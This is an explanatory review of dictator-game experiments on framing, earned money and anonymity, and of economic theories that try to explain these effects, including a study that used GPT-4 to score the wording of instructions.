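The largest gaps between give and take frames come from an experiment with a charity. In *Charitable giving*, Keser, Kliemt and Späth (2023) placed €10 in coins in front of each of 239 students in private cubicles at the University of Göttingen. The money could also go to the International Federation of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which few of the students knew much about. Half the students read that the money was for them and half that it was for the charity, in both cases unless they decided otherwise. The instructions did not use the words for giving, taking or donating. Students then pocketed their share and left the rest on the table.

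The experimenters also varied how much they told students about the charity beforehand.

| Information about the charity | Donated in give frame | Donated in take frame |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than its name | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| A description read aloud | 16.5% | 51.4% |
| The description and a short film | 24.6% | 46.9% |

When students had the least information about the charity, they left it more than four times as much in the take frame, where the money started out as the charity's, as in the give frame, where it started out as their own. The gap shrank from 41 percentage points to 22 as students learned more, mainly because donations rose in the give frame. The amount of information made no significant difference in the take frame. Perhaps students who knew little about the charity treated the initial allocation as a hint about the proper thing to do, and relied on it less once they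 had their own reasons to donate.

The initial allocation also worked as a default. Typing "0" left everything with the charity in the take frame and nothing in the give frame. Keser and colleagues made everyone wait thirty seconds before moving on, which made a quick answer less appealing, but some students may still have accepted the initial allocation.

Not all experiments with charities show such an effect. Keser and colleagues cite an earlier one that found none. Its participants chose from a list of well-known charities, so a hint about what is proper would presumably have mattered less. Flage's pool includes a 2021 working paper by Keser and Späth that appears to be an earlier version of the Göttingen experiment. The pool has only six charity comparisons, so that one experiment may account for much of the larger effect Flage found for charities.

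Across 24 studies that collected data after the Covid-19 pandemic began, dictators gave about the same proportion whether or not the instructions referred to the pandemic, although only seven of the 123 estimates involved such wording. Dictators gave roughly 6 to 9 percentage points more to recipients with a connection to Covid-19, but this comparison changes who receives the money, so the difference is not an effect of wording alone.

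### A reminder that the recipient depends on the dictator

Brañas-Garza (2006), in *Promoting helping behavior with framing in dictator games*, tested such a reminder by adding one sentence to the end of otherwise identical instructions: "Note that he relies on you." Dictators who read it gave significantly more. Low offers became much rarer, according to *Note that he relies on you*, a 2007 Natural Rationality blog post about the work. He ran the comparison both in a classroom and as a regular economics experiment.

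Natural Rationality concludes that people are less selfish the more they know about each other. But the sentence at the end of the instructions tells the dictator almost nothing about the recipient, and nothing about the rules that she could not work out herself. It may instead draw her attention to a responsibility she would otherwise have overlooked. It may equally show her what the experimenter hopes she will do, since there is little other reason to end the instructions with it. Brañas-Garza's comparison cannot separate these two explanations, and only the first would make the extra giving evidence of concern for the recipient.

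### Whose money does it seem to be?

Experimenters can change giving without meaning to. *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, compares three sets of standard dictator-game instructions in a classroom. The instructions differed only slightly, but they gave students quite different ideas of who was entitled to the money. Students who thought their task was to distribute a sum gave an average of 52%, while those who thought it was to be generous with their own money gave 35%. That 17-point gap is about twice the average difference between give and take frames, and it arose between instructions that researchers had treated as interchangeable. The result seems to support Hoffman and colleagues' complaint about the phrase "provisionally allocated".

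Ownership also best explains why some wordings matter much more than others. Social labels contain no information about who has a claim to the money, and they have had no detectable effect. Moving a windfall from one anonymous student to another suggests only a weak claim, because both players know that the experimenter supplied the money minutes earlier. The resulting shift is about 5 percentage points. Telling students that €10 is for a charity suggests a much stronger claim, and it moved donations by 22 to 41 points. "Steal" implies both that someone else has a claim and that ignoring it is wrong, and it roughly doubled the share of generous choices compared with "take". Brañas-Garza's reminder is the exception, since it raised giving without any hint about who owned the money.

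## Do people give less when the money was earned?

Wording can only hint at who owns the money in a dictator game. Experimenters can strengthen one player's claim to the money by having that player earn it before the game begins. If dictators respond to ownership, they should give less when they earned the money themselves and more when the recipient earned it.

Some experiments have found that people give less when the money was earned, and others have found that they don't. The fall in giving can be nearly total. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) describes a setting in which 95% of dictators gave nothing.

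### Winning the role of dictator

In some experiments players earn the money, and in others they earn only the right to decide. Hoffman and colleagues used their quiz to choose who would be the dictator, but supplied the $10 themselves. The idea of earning the role came from earlier bargaining experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which two people met face to face to split $14. One of them, the controller, would get $12 if they failed to agree. When the experimenters chose the controller at random, all 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller took $7 when she could have had $12. When the controller had won the role in a contest, and the instructions stressed this, only 4 of 22 pairs split evenly, and controllers took $12.52 on average.

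In Hoffman and colleagues' dictator game, the instructions described the division of $10 as a sale. The dictator named a price and the recipient had to pay it, so a price of $8 left the dictator with $8 and the recipient with $2. Dictators who had won their role in a quiz gave significantly less than dictators who read the same instructions but had not won their role (p = 0.01). More than a fifth of the quiz winners gave $3 or $4, but only 4% gave $4 and none gave half.

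The quiz may have changed more than the students' sense of what they had earned. It made the better-informed students dictators, and they may have been less generous to begin with. The instructions may also have played a part, since students in a version for the ultimatum game read that making the proposal was "a definite advantage in this experiment". Random assignment may itself affect giving, because people often use lotteries to share things fairly. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that students might see it as fair treatment by the experimenter and feel they should be fair to each other.

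### Earned money and anonymity

Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money itself. According to *Do haves count have-nots' work?* (Ogawa, Takemoto and colleagues, 2009), dictators answered 17 questions from the GMAT, a business school admissions test. High scorers received $40 and low scorers $10. Among dictators who had earned their money and chose under double-blind conditions, 95% gave nothing. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) puts the figure at 97% when the stakes were also high.

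Cherry and colleagues compare their result with a 1996 experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, in which dictators divided a windfall under complete anonymity. About 40% of those dictators still shared. Earning the money therefore seems to have removed most of the giving that remained under anonymity, although this is a comparison between different experiments.

In *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Oxoby and Spraggon (2004) ran a cleaner test because they kept anonymity the same and changed who earned the money. They recruited 168 pairs of students in Canada and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. Graduate assistants who knew none of the participants ran the sessions, which protects anonymity slightly less than a double-blind procedure. In the baseline, dictators received $10, $20 or $40 at random. In a second treatment, dictators first had 45 minutes to answer 20 questions from the GMAT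 and the GRE, a similar test for graduate schools. Up to 8 correct answers earned $10, 9 to 14 earned $20, and 15 or more earned $40.

About a quarter of the baseline dictators gave nothing, compared with all of those who had earned the money. Anonymity cannot explain this difference, and the exam could not have picked out less generous people, because dictators were chosen at random. The sample sizes imply that only 24 dictators earned their money, so up to about 14% of such people might give, still far below the three quarters who gave from a windfall.

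The effect of anonymity is less consistent, as the disagreement between Hoffman and colleagues and Bolton and colleagues showed. Buchanan and colleagues removed anonymity instead. At a shopping mall in California, they held up $20 in one-dollar bills and asked each dictator how much to carry over to a stranger standing about 40 feet away. Dictators gave 61% on average with no camera, 41% when a camera recorded them for possible display on the internet, and 59% when their friends could also watch on a monitor.

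All three averages were well above the 26% in the laboratory experiments that Buchanan and colleagues used for comparison. Contrary to their prediction, giving did not rise with each step towards publicity. Each treatment had only 22 to 28 dictators, so the lower giving on camera could be due to chance. Only 18% of the shoppers approached agreed to take part, and those who did may be unusually obliging. The money was also a windfall in every treatment, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether shoppers would have been as generous with money they had earned.

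### When the recipient earned the money

In Oxoby and Spraggon's third treatment, recipients took the exam and dictators divided the money the recipients had earned. Recipients knew beforehand that a dictator could keep all of it. Dictators knew how the pay depended on the score, and had up to ten minutes to look through the exam and judge how hard it was.

| Money to divide | Mean share given, windfall | Mean share given, recipient earned it | Gave nothing, windfall | Gave nothing, recipient earned it |
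|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 23.5% | 27.5% | 35% | 38% |
| $20 | 20.2% | 46.0% | 26% | 3% |
| $40 | 20.0% | 63.8% | 11% | 0% |

Across all three amounts, dictators gave an average of about 21% of a windfall and about 49% of money the recipient had earned. No dictator gave away more than half of a windfall, but about 40% did so when the recipient had earned the money. When the recipient had earned $40, the median dictator gave $30.

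Larger sums alone cannot explain this, because baseline dictators gave about the same percentage whatever the amount. The experimenters matched dictators with recipients at random, so the dictators with $40 were not more generous people to begin with. A recipient could produce $10 without answering any questions correctly, and dictators treated recipients who produced $10 much like those in the baseline. Dictators apparently rewarded the effort or skill they inferred from the larger sums.

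Some of the increase might come from wording. Oxoby and Spraggon avoided the words "earned" and "allocated" in describing the experiment, but a practice question for dictators called the money the other person's endowment, which could by itself raise transfers a little. The phrase cannot explain why recipients with better scores received a larger share, because every dictator in the treatment read it.

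Bradley Ruffle had found a similar pattern in 1998. By Oxoby and Spraggon's account, he ranked recipients on a general-knowledge quiz and gave dictators $10 to divide with a recipient from the top half, or $4 with one from the bottom half. Dictators gave high scorers 45% on average (about $4.50) and low scorers 23% (about $0.90). They gave 34% when chance determined the amount, so a high score increased the share a recipient got and a low score seems to have reduced it.

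### Why greater selfishness is not enough

Dictators gave more than twice as large a share of the money when the recipient had earned it in an exam as when it was an ordinary windfall. Experiments in which only dictators worked would suggest that people are generous with free money and selfish with their own. That is hard to square with the exam result, because the money was free to the dictator in both cases. Dictators' choices must have depended partly on what they thought the recipient was due.

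Cherry and colleagues argued that people must bargain over legitimate assets before they will behave rationally, by which they meant keeping everything. But when the recipient has done no work, a selfish person and someone who thinks people are entitled to what they work for would both keep all the money they earned. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to have the recipient earn the money, because the selfish person would still keep everything and the other would not.

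Dictators were still self-interested, however. Those who earned $40 on the exam kept all of it, but when the recipient had earned the $40, the average dictator kept more than $14 of it. People seem to apply the principle more strictly when it benefits them.

Oxoby and Spraggon think dictators also gave generously because they saw the recipients' effort on the exam as a sign of trust and repaid it. Recipients who worked hard took a risk, because the dictator could leave them with nothing, yet two thirds of the recipients got at least 11 questions right. If Oxoby and Spraggon are right, the transfers reflect gratitude as well as respect for the recipients' claim to the money, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives.

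Ogawa and colleagues' experiment helps a little because the recipients' work produced no money that anyone could return. The experiment, at Kyoto Sangyo University, had four conditions, in which dictators, recipients, both or neither spent 15 minutes on 100 addition and subtraction problems before each of three rounds of the game. Dictators who worked earned between 150 and 1,200 yen depending on their score, while those who did not work received 1,200 yen (about $11). Recipients who worked earned nothing, but the dictator learned roughly how well they had done.

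| | Recipient did not work | Recipient worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator did not work | 16.9% given | 27.5% given |
| Dictator worked | 11.1% given | 10.1% given |

Dictators with a windfall gave more to recipients who had worked, even though that work had added nothing to the money being divided. Ownership of what one produces therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The dictators may have thought that effort deserves a reward, or felt sorry for people who had done dull arithmetic for nothing.

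When the dictators had worked, the recipient's work made no detectable difference to giving. Ogawa and colleagues describe this as a lexicographic ordering, meaning that one consideration takes absolute priority over another. On this reading, dictators consider the recipient's effort only if they have no earned claim of their own. That would be a rather self-serving view of what people deserve, although it may also matter that only the dictator's work had brought in any money. List's mail sorters were more even-handed and mostly left each other's pay alone.

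The Kyoto figures are less certain than they look. Each treatment had only 18 to 28 dictators after the experimenters removed those who had misunderstood the game, often by thinking that the recipient was making the same decision about them. The statistical tests also appear to treat each dictator's three choices as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because someone who gives nothing in one round is likely to give nothing in the next.

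### How large is the windfall effect?

Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022) pooled laboratory dictator games in *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations* and found that people give more from unearned money. Engel's earlier meta-study also found that dictators who had to earn their money gave significantly less, according to Lehtinen (2024) in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*. Dictators who could take money that the recipient had earned took less of it, but this result was only weakly significant.

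The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. When recipients did no work, making the dictator work lowered the average gift by about 6 percentage points in Kyoto and by 21 in Canada. The Kyoto dictators still gave about 11% of their earnings, while the Canadian ones gave nothing. The experiments differed in country, number of rounds, and the length and difficulty of the task, so it is hard to know which difference explains the gap. The Canadian result and Cherry and colleagues' 95% are best read as extremes that particular procedures can produce. Lehtinen notes that most of the significant factors in Engel's study each explain less than 10% of the variation in giving, so the source of the money is only one of many influences.

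Experimenters often give better performers larger sums to divide, as Cherry and colleagues did, so the effect of earning the money can be hard to separate from the effect of larger stakes. A 2019 meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues, which Lehtinen summarises, found that larger stakes reduce the proportion given, but only slightly. Few of the Western experiments it covered used more than $20.

Very large stakes may strengthen people's claim to money they did not earn. Lehtinen describes an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues (2015) in Bangladeshi villages, where the smaller sum was about a day's wages and the larger about five months' income. With the smaller sum, recipients ended up with 25% when the dictator started with the money and 29% when the recipient started with it and the dictator could take it. With the larger sum, these shares were 3.7% and 32.6%. The starting position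 apparently mattered a great deal at the larger sum, even though nobody had worked for the money.

### Money that both players produced

In most of these experiments, only one player's work produces money, so there is little doubt about who earned it. When both players contribute, people can disagree about what each deserves. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied this disagreement in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), using a dictator game that followed a production phase. Each player chose how much to invest, but the experimenters set the rate of return, so a player's contribution depended partly on her own choice and partly on a rate she could not control.

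They considered three principles. A strict egalitarian divides the total equally. A libertarian gives each player what that player's investment produced. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so she rewards the investment and ignores the rate of return.

Suppose Anna invests $10 and the experimenters multiply it by four, while Ben invests $20 and gets only $20 back. Together they have $60. A strict egalitarian would give each of them $30, a libertarian would give Anna $40 and Ben $20, and a liberal egalitarian would give Anna $20 and Ben $40. Either of the last two splits could be described as giving people what they earned, because the libertarian goes by how much each person's investment produced and the liberal egalitarian goes by how much each person invested.

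If Anna is the dictator and gives Ben $20, she may be a libertarian doing what she thinks is fair. She may also be a strict egalitarian who keeps $10 more than her fair share, or a liberal egalitarian who keeps $20 more. We can't tell which from her gift alone, so Cappelen, Hole and their co-authors had to estimate how common the three principles were from many divisions. Seeing what Anna does in Ben's position would help, because a libertarian acting on her principle would then give away $40 of the $60 and look like one of the most generous people in the experiment.

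## Which theories can explain these shifts?

Cappelen, Hole and their co-authors turned the three fairness principles into a formula. A dictator who keeps x dollars, and believes that her fair share is p, has utility

a·x − (b/2)·(x − p)²

where a is the weight she puts on money and b the weight she puts on fairness. She does best at x = p + a/b, so she keeps a fixed amount more than she thinks is fair. If a/b is $10, a strict egalitarian in Anna's position keeps $40 of the $60. The experiment classed about 43% of people as liberal egalitarians, 40% as strict egalitarians and 17% as libertarians, according to Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*.

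The formula suits games with earned money because p depends on who produced what. In a windfall game nobody has produced anything, so an equal split is fair under all three principles, and the formula reduces to a dislike of inequality. That dislike alone would then have to explain the effects of taking options and wording.

### A dislike of unequal outcomes

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known model of this dislike in 1999. With two players, a person's utility is

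U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where x is her own payoff and y is the other player's. The envy weight α measures how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and the guilt weight β how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone with a β of 1 would gain nothing from an extra dollar while she was ahead.

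In List's experiment, a dictator who transfers g ends with 10 − g and the recipient with 5 + g. The dictator is ahead by 5 − 2g as long as g is below $2.50, so her utility is

U = (10 − g) − β(5 − 2g) = 10 − 5β − (1 − 2β)g

Up to $2.50, each dollar she gives costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving raises her utility only if β, her guilt weight, is above one half. Giving more than $2.50 would leave her with less than the recipient, adding envy to the lost money. She therefore gives exactly $2.50 if β is above one half, and otherwise gives as little as the rules allow.

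For example, someone with a β of 0.6 gets a utility of 7.5 from giving $2.50, 7.0 from doing nothing and 6.8 from taking $1. With a β of 0.4, the utilities are 7.5, 8.0 and 8.2. Adding a taking option should therefore lead people who would otherwise give nothing to take, while givers should still give. Since 71% gave in the baseline, 71% should also have given in Take ($1) and Take ($5), but only 35% and 10% did.

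A smaller problem is that the model predicts baseline gifts of either nothing or $2.50, except from someone whose β is exactly one half, but the average giver gave about $1.90. Other models allow gifts in between, such as one by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels in which utility depends on a person's own payoff and her share of the total.

As Cox and colleagues explain, that flexibility does not explain the effect of the taking option. In all the leading models preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like a compromise between two equally good splits at least as much as either of them. If such a person's favourite split involves giving $1, adding a more selfish option does not change her choice. The share of dictators who gave nothing or took money in Take ($1) should therefore have equalled the 29% who gave nothing in the baseline, but it was 65%.

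Outcome-based models do better when the price of giving changes. James Andreoni and John Miller varied what dictators gave up for each token the recipient received, from a quarter of a token to three tokens. In Capraro and colleagues' summary, 23% of dictators were perfectly selfish, 14% equalised payoffs, and 6% gave only when giving cost them less than the recipient gained. A formula with two adjustable weights described the remaining dictators' choices. The models fail when the experimenter keeps the price fixed and changes the available options or the starting position.

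### Should an extra option change how people rank the others?

Rational people need not have convex preferences. For example, a dictator might prefer taking $1 to giving $2, and giving $2 to doing nothing. It would be odd but consistent for her to give $2 when taking isn't allowed and take $1 when it is.

A weaker requirement, contraction consistency, applies to anyone with a single fixed ranking of the possible splits. If they choose an option from a large menu, they should choose it again from any smaller menu that still contains it. List's baseline is the Take ($1) menu without the option to take the dollar. A dictator who does nothing in Take ($1) should therefore do nothing in the baseline, and one who gives $2 should also give $2 in the baseline. The rule doesn't predict what a dictator who took the dollar would do in the baseline.

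List never observed the same person in two treatments, but the rule still limits how the choices of similar groups can differ. Under the rule, anyone who would transfer a particular amount of $0 or more in Take ($1) would transfer the same amount in the baseline. People who would take the dollar in Take ($1) would also have to choose a transfer of $0 or more in the baseline. So no such transfer can be more common in Take ($1) than in the baseline, and the share of givers can fall only if some people who would give in the baseline would take the dollar in Take ($1). That share fell by 36 percentage points, so if the rule holds, at least 36% of dictators in Take ($1) must have taken the dollar.

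Published accounts disagree about whether that many dictators took money. List's averages imply that about 22% did, and Capraro and colleagues put the figure at 20%. By either figure, doing nothing was more common in Take ($1) than in the baseline. This breaks the rule, but chance could produce a difference of that size in such small groups. Cox and colleagues, List among them, put the share of takers above 40% and find only one violation, a transfer of $1.50 that two people chose in Take ($1). They add that the test has little power because so many dictators chose an option that the baseline lacked. List's data are therefore strong evidence against convex preferences but weak evidence, if any, against contraction consistency.

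Korenok and colleagues' experiment is harder for outcome-based theories to explain. If people had any fixed ranking of splits, convex or not, they should have chosen the same split on average whoever started with the money, but they did not.

The economist Amartya Sen, who called contraction consistency "Property α" in his 1971 work on rational choice, later argued that breaking it can be reasonable. Suppose a polite guest declines the only apple left in a bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The second apple has changed her choice between the first apple and nothing. Her choices make sense because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one. Economists call this menu dependence. A dictator who gives $2 when she can only give, and nothing when she can also take, may have a similar reason, because doing nothing is no longer the meanest choice.

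If the meaning of an option can change with every menu, this defence can make almost any pair of choices count as reasonable. Researchers can test the idea only if they specify, without looking at what people chose, how a menu changes an option's meaning.

### A moral cost of selfishness

Steven Levitt and List proposed in 2007 that people weigh money against a moral cost or benefit. In simplified form, utility is

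u = w(x) + m(x, n, s)

where w is the value of the money x, and m is the moral value of the action. The moral value depends on the harm to others, on the norms n that apply, and on the scrutiny s that the person is under.

List used this framework to interpret his results. If the moral cost of taking is the same for any amount, a dictator takes whenever the gain exceeds that cost. More people should then take $5 than $1, and nearly twice as many did. Taking money that someone has worked for presumably has a higher moral cost, and fewer dictators took money in the Earnings treatment.

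The fall in giving is harder to explain this way. List noted that the moral cost of giving nothing seemed to work differently from the moral cost of taking everything. His suggestion that the taking option changes the norm, n, may well be right, but the formula doesn't specify when n changes or by how much. The framework therefore fits this result but would also have fit the opposite one. Its clearest independent prediction is that scrutiny increases giving, but the experiments with anonymity and cameras gave mixed results.

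### Warm glow and the discomfort of taking

Korenok and colleagues describe a warm glow from giving and a stronger cold prickle from taking. Together, these feelings predict the usual result, that dictators keep less in the take frame than in the give frame. A dictator who starts with $10 can keep $8 without taking anything, but if the recipient starts with the $10, the dictator has to take $8 to end up with the same amount.

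These feelings don't predict List's result. Giving $1 produces the same glow whether or not the dictator could have taken, and doing nothing produces neither feeling. She might take if given the option, but having it cannot make doing nothing better than giving $1. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, also fails to predict the result if people measure gains and losses from their starting money, because List's taking option left that money unchanged.

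### Moral reference points

Cox and colleagues try to specify in advance how both the menu and the starting money matter. They propose that people judge a split against a moral reference point, which has one number for each player. The recipient's number is what she would get if the dictator took as much as the rules allowed. The dictator's number is the average of her starting money and what she would have left if the recipient got as much as possible. The higher a player's number, the more she should end up with.

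In List's baseline, the dictator starts with $10 and would have $5 left after the largest possible gift, so her number is $7.50. The recipient's is $5, because the dictator cannot take anything. Adding a taking option leaves the dictator's number at $7.50 but lowers the recipient's to $4 in Take ($1) and $0 in Take ($5). The same dictator may therefore give something when she cannot take and do nothing when she can, a switch that a fixed ranking rules out.

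In Korenok and colleagues' experiment, the recipient's number is always zero and the dictator's is half her starting money, so the dictator's number falls from $10 to $0 as the recipient's starting share rises. Under the theory, the dictator should keep less at each of the four steps, and dictators did so at three. Cox and colleagues designed the reference points with both experiments in mind, so these successes don't test the theory.

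Their own experiments are better tests. In one version of the sticker game, each child started with six stickers and could give away up to four, and children kept 5.03 on average. In another, each child started with two and could take up to four, which allowed the same final splits, and children kept 4.50. This difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction. When children started with six and could either give or take, they kept 6.84.

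The last comparison is less decisive because of how Cox and colleagues compared menus of different sizes. Their statistical method treats a child who took stickers as if she had kept the most that the giving version allowed. A child who takes when she can and gives when she can't therefore counts as evidence for reference points, even though contraction consistency also permits this behaviour.

Among 306 student dictators at Georgia State University, three of four tests of the recipient's number came out as predicted. But in two of the three settings where students faced the same final splits in a giving and a taking version, the average amounts they kept did not differ in the predicted direction.

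A reference point depends only on amounts of money, so the theory implies that replacing "boost" with "steal" should make no difference. For earned money, Cox and colleagues suggest giving the dictator's starting money more than half the weight if she earned it, and less than half if the recipient earned it. The results they cite as support, from Cherry and colleagues and from Oxoby and Spraggon, fit this suggestion, but those experiments did not test it.

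### Measuring what people consider appropriate

Another approach is to ask people how a menu or a change of wording affects what is proper. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, model a dictator's utility as

utility = value of the money + weight × appropriateness

Appropriateness runs from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The weight measures how much a person cares about doing what others consider appropriate, and it stays the same when the situation changes.

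Suppose a dictator has $10 and gives people's ratings of each choice a weight of 4, measured in dollars. If people rate an equal split at 0.9 and keeping all $10 at −0.8, splitting is worth 5 + 4 × 0.9 = 8.6 to her and keeping everything is worth 10 − 4 × 0.8 = 6.8, so she splits. Now suppose the recipient has some money of his own and she may take $1 of it. Keeping her $10 looks less bad than before, so its rating rises to 0, while people rate taking the dollar at −0.9. Keeping her $10 is now worth 10, splitting is still worth 8.6, and taking the dollar is worth 11 − 4 × 0.9 = 7.4. She therefore keeps her $10 and gives nothing, even though her weight is still 4.

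Krupka and Weber measured appropriateness by asking 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to rate every possible action in dictator games on a four-point scale. The raters read descriptions of the games but never played them. At the end, the experimenters drew one action at random and paid a rater a bonus of $5 or $10 if her rating of it matched the most common one in her session. The bonus rewarded raters for reporting the shared view instead of their own.

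Each rater first saw one of two games with the same eleven final splits. In the standard game, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" game, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5.

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
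| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber drew two predictions from these ratings. More dictators should split equally in the bully game, because every choice more selfish than that looks worse there. Dictators who do not split equally should also be more likely to take everything, because taking a little already looks bad and taking the rest adds less disapproval.

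Krupka and Weber tested the predictions on 106 new dictators, who chose anonymously using envelopes of cash. Recipients received an average of $2.46 in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game, as predicted. Among those who left the recipient less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. They report this second difference as significant (p = 0.03) in an analysis that adjusts for class size and groups the data by session. A plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the support for the second prediction is weak.

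#### Does the same weight fit other experiments?

From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated that the average dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Those ratings are two points apart, so the weight is about $2.80 per point, somewhat less than the invented dictator's.

The raters also judged List's games. They rated giving nothing at −0.75 in the baseline and −0.26 when the dictator could take $1. Gifts of up to $1.50 also became more acceptable, while the ratings of gifts of $2.50 or more hardly changed. This is direct evidence for List's suggestion that the menu changes the norm. But the change is smaller than in the invented example. At the weight that Krupka and Weber estimate for List's dictators, the change in ratings makes giving nothing more attractive by only about 65 cents, enough to move people who were already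 close to indifferent. In their model, the rest of the shift comes from the appeal of the extra dollar itself.

The raters also considered a game in which Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber let dictators leave with $10 before the recipient learned of the game. Leaving produces the same payoffs as staying and giving nothing, but most dictators left, and average giving fell by about half. The raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying to keep everything at −0.82, a difference that can explain the dictators' behavior when outcome-based preferences cannot. In a similar experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, some dictators gave up $1 to avoid the game.

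Krupka and Weber then used the weights from their own experiment to predict the choices in List's and Lazear and colleagues' experiments. The predicted changes between treatments generally matched the actual ones, although the weights predicted too much fair behaviour in List's $5 game. They also estimated the weights separately for each experiment. These estimates imply that dictators would give up $5.68 to act appropriately in Lazear and colleagues' game and $2.67 in List's. Going by the standard errors they report, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between $2.67 and $5.66, although Krupka and Weber describe the concern for norms as fairly constant. They suggest that the smaller stakes in List's game may explain the difference, and they expect much higher stakes to need different weights too.

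Raters are unlikely to have simply reported what they would do or what they expected others to do, because they rated the equal split highest and most dictators don't choose it. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, also found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so a rater's own interest in the outcome does not seem to distort the ratings.

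A deeper limitation is that the theory predicts behaviour from ratings but does not explain the ratings, such as why giving nothing becomes more acceptable once taking is possible. Researchers therefore have to collect new ratings before they can predict behaviour in a new game.

### Are dictators doing what the experimenter seems to want?

Experimenter demand may also explain the shifts. According to this theory, dictators infer from the usual set of options that they ought to give, and adding an option to take weakens that impression.

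Wanting to please the experimenter is difficult to separate from following a norm, because in both cases the dictator uses the menu to work out what is proper. A dictator who is following a norm should behave similarly wherever people share that norm, but one who is trying to please the experimenter may not give the same way outside the laboratory. The appropriateness ratings don't settle the matter, since raters could also infer the experimenter's wishes from the menu and change what they consider appropriate.

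To measure how strong such pressure usually is, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth in 2018 told some participants which result the researchers expected. Across eleven standard tasks, the resulting bounds on demand effects averaged about 0.13 standard deviations. In the dictator games that Flage pooled, that would be roughly 40 cents out of $10. List's $1 taking option lowered the average transfer by a fifth of the money available, or $2 out of $10. Demand of the usual size therefore seems too weak to explain List's result, but it could explain much of the difference between give and take frames in the ordinary game, which Flage puts at about 50 cents. A menu of options may convey a stronger hint than a sentence in the instructions does, but nobody has measured that for the taking option.

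Demand, or the wish to please the experimenter, might explain why more people split equally in the bully game, but not why those who didn't split equally might be more inclined to take everything. It also doesn't obviously explain why, under the same instructions, dictators gave a far larger share of the money when the recipient had earned $40 than when the recipient had earned $10.

### Preferences about descriptions

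Theories based on amounts of money cannot explain why "steal" and "boost" lead to different choices. Capraro and colleagues propose that people have preferences about how an outcome is described as well as about the outcome itself. In a language-based model, a person assigns a utility to each complete description of a situation in some language. "I steal 50 cents" and "I don't boost the other player" can then have different utilities, even if both players end up with the same money. Standard game theory is the special case in which the descriptions contain only the players' strategies.

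The descriptions can also be coarse. A shopper who thinks in categories such as "under $60" treats $59.98 and $59.99 alike but reacts to $60. A dictator might think only in the categories "gave something", "gave nothing" and "took", which would explain why a very small gift can feel quite different from no gift.

Capraro and colleagues note that language-based models can explain every pattern they review, including the effects of taking options. This flexibility is also the approach's weakness, because the models can fit any behaviour unless something restricts the utility they assign to each description.

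In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) tried to supply a restriction. They collected 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles and gave each set to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They asked it to estimate how positively 1,000 people in the country concerned would rate keeping everything, keeping half and giving everything away, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each set, they then calculated how much better the generous actions sounded than the selfish one. Within experiments, each extra point of difference was associated with a 0.08 rise in the rate of generous behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13).

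The scores capture the contrast between the extreme verbs. For "steal", the selfish action scored 1.5 and the generous one 6.5, a gap of 5 points, compared with 2.5 for "boost". But "donate" scored the same as "boost", although it seemed to produce more than twice as much generosity. Going by the scores, dictators in one of Dreber and colleagues' experiments should be less generous when the instructions describe taking, but in most experiments dictators leave the recipient more in a take frame. GPT-4's training text may also have included some of these published studies, in which case its ratings would partly reflect their results. The analysis shows that the tone of the instructions is related to giving, but it is a weak test of the general theory.

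### What did each theory predict in advance?

A result supports a theory more strongly if the theory implied it beforehand than if someone fitted the theory to it later. In the table, "accommodates" means that the theory can describe the result only after someone has chosen a norm, weight or utility to match it.

| Theory | Adding a taking option | Changing who starts with the money | Earning the money | Changing only the verb |
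|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | Wrongly predicts no fall in givers | Wrongly predicts no change | Wrongly predicts no change | Wrongly predicts no change |
| Fairness principles | Wrongly predicts no fall in givers | Wrongly predicts no change | Predicts more for whoever earned it | Wrongly predicts no change |
| Warm glow and cold prickle | Cannot explain a switch from giving to doing nothing | Predicts | No prediction | No prediction |
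| Moral cost | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts less taking, accommodates the rest | Accommodates |
| Moral reference points | Accommodates List's result; later tests mostly favourable | Accommodates Korenok's result; later tests mixed | Accommodates | Wrongly predicts no change |
| Appropriateness ratings | Predicts, from ratings collected after the choices | Predicted in advance | Needs new ratings | Predicts, given ratings of each verb |
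| Experimenter demand | Predicts fewer gifts | No clear prediction | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| Language-based preferences | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts, if someone scores the descriptions first |

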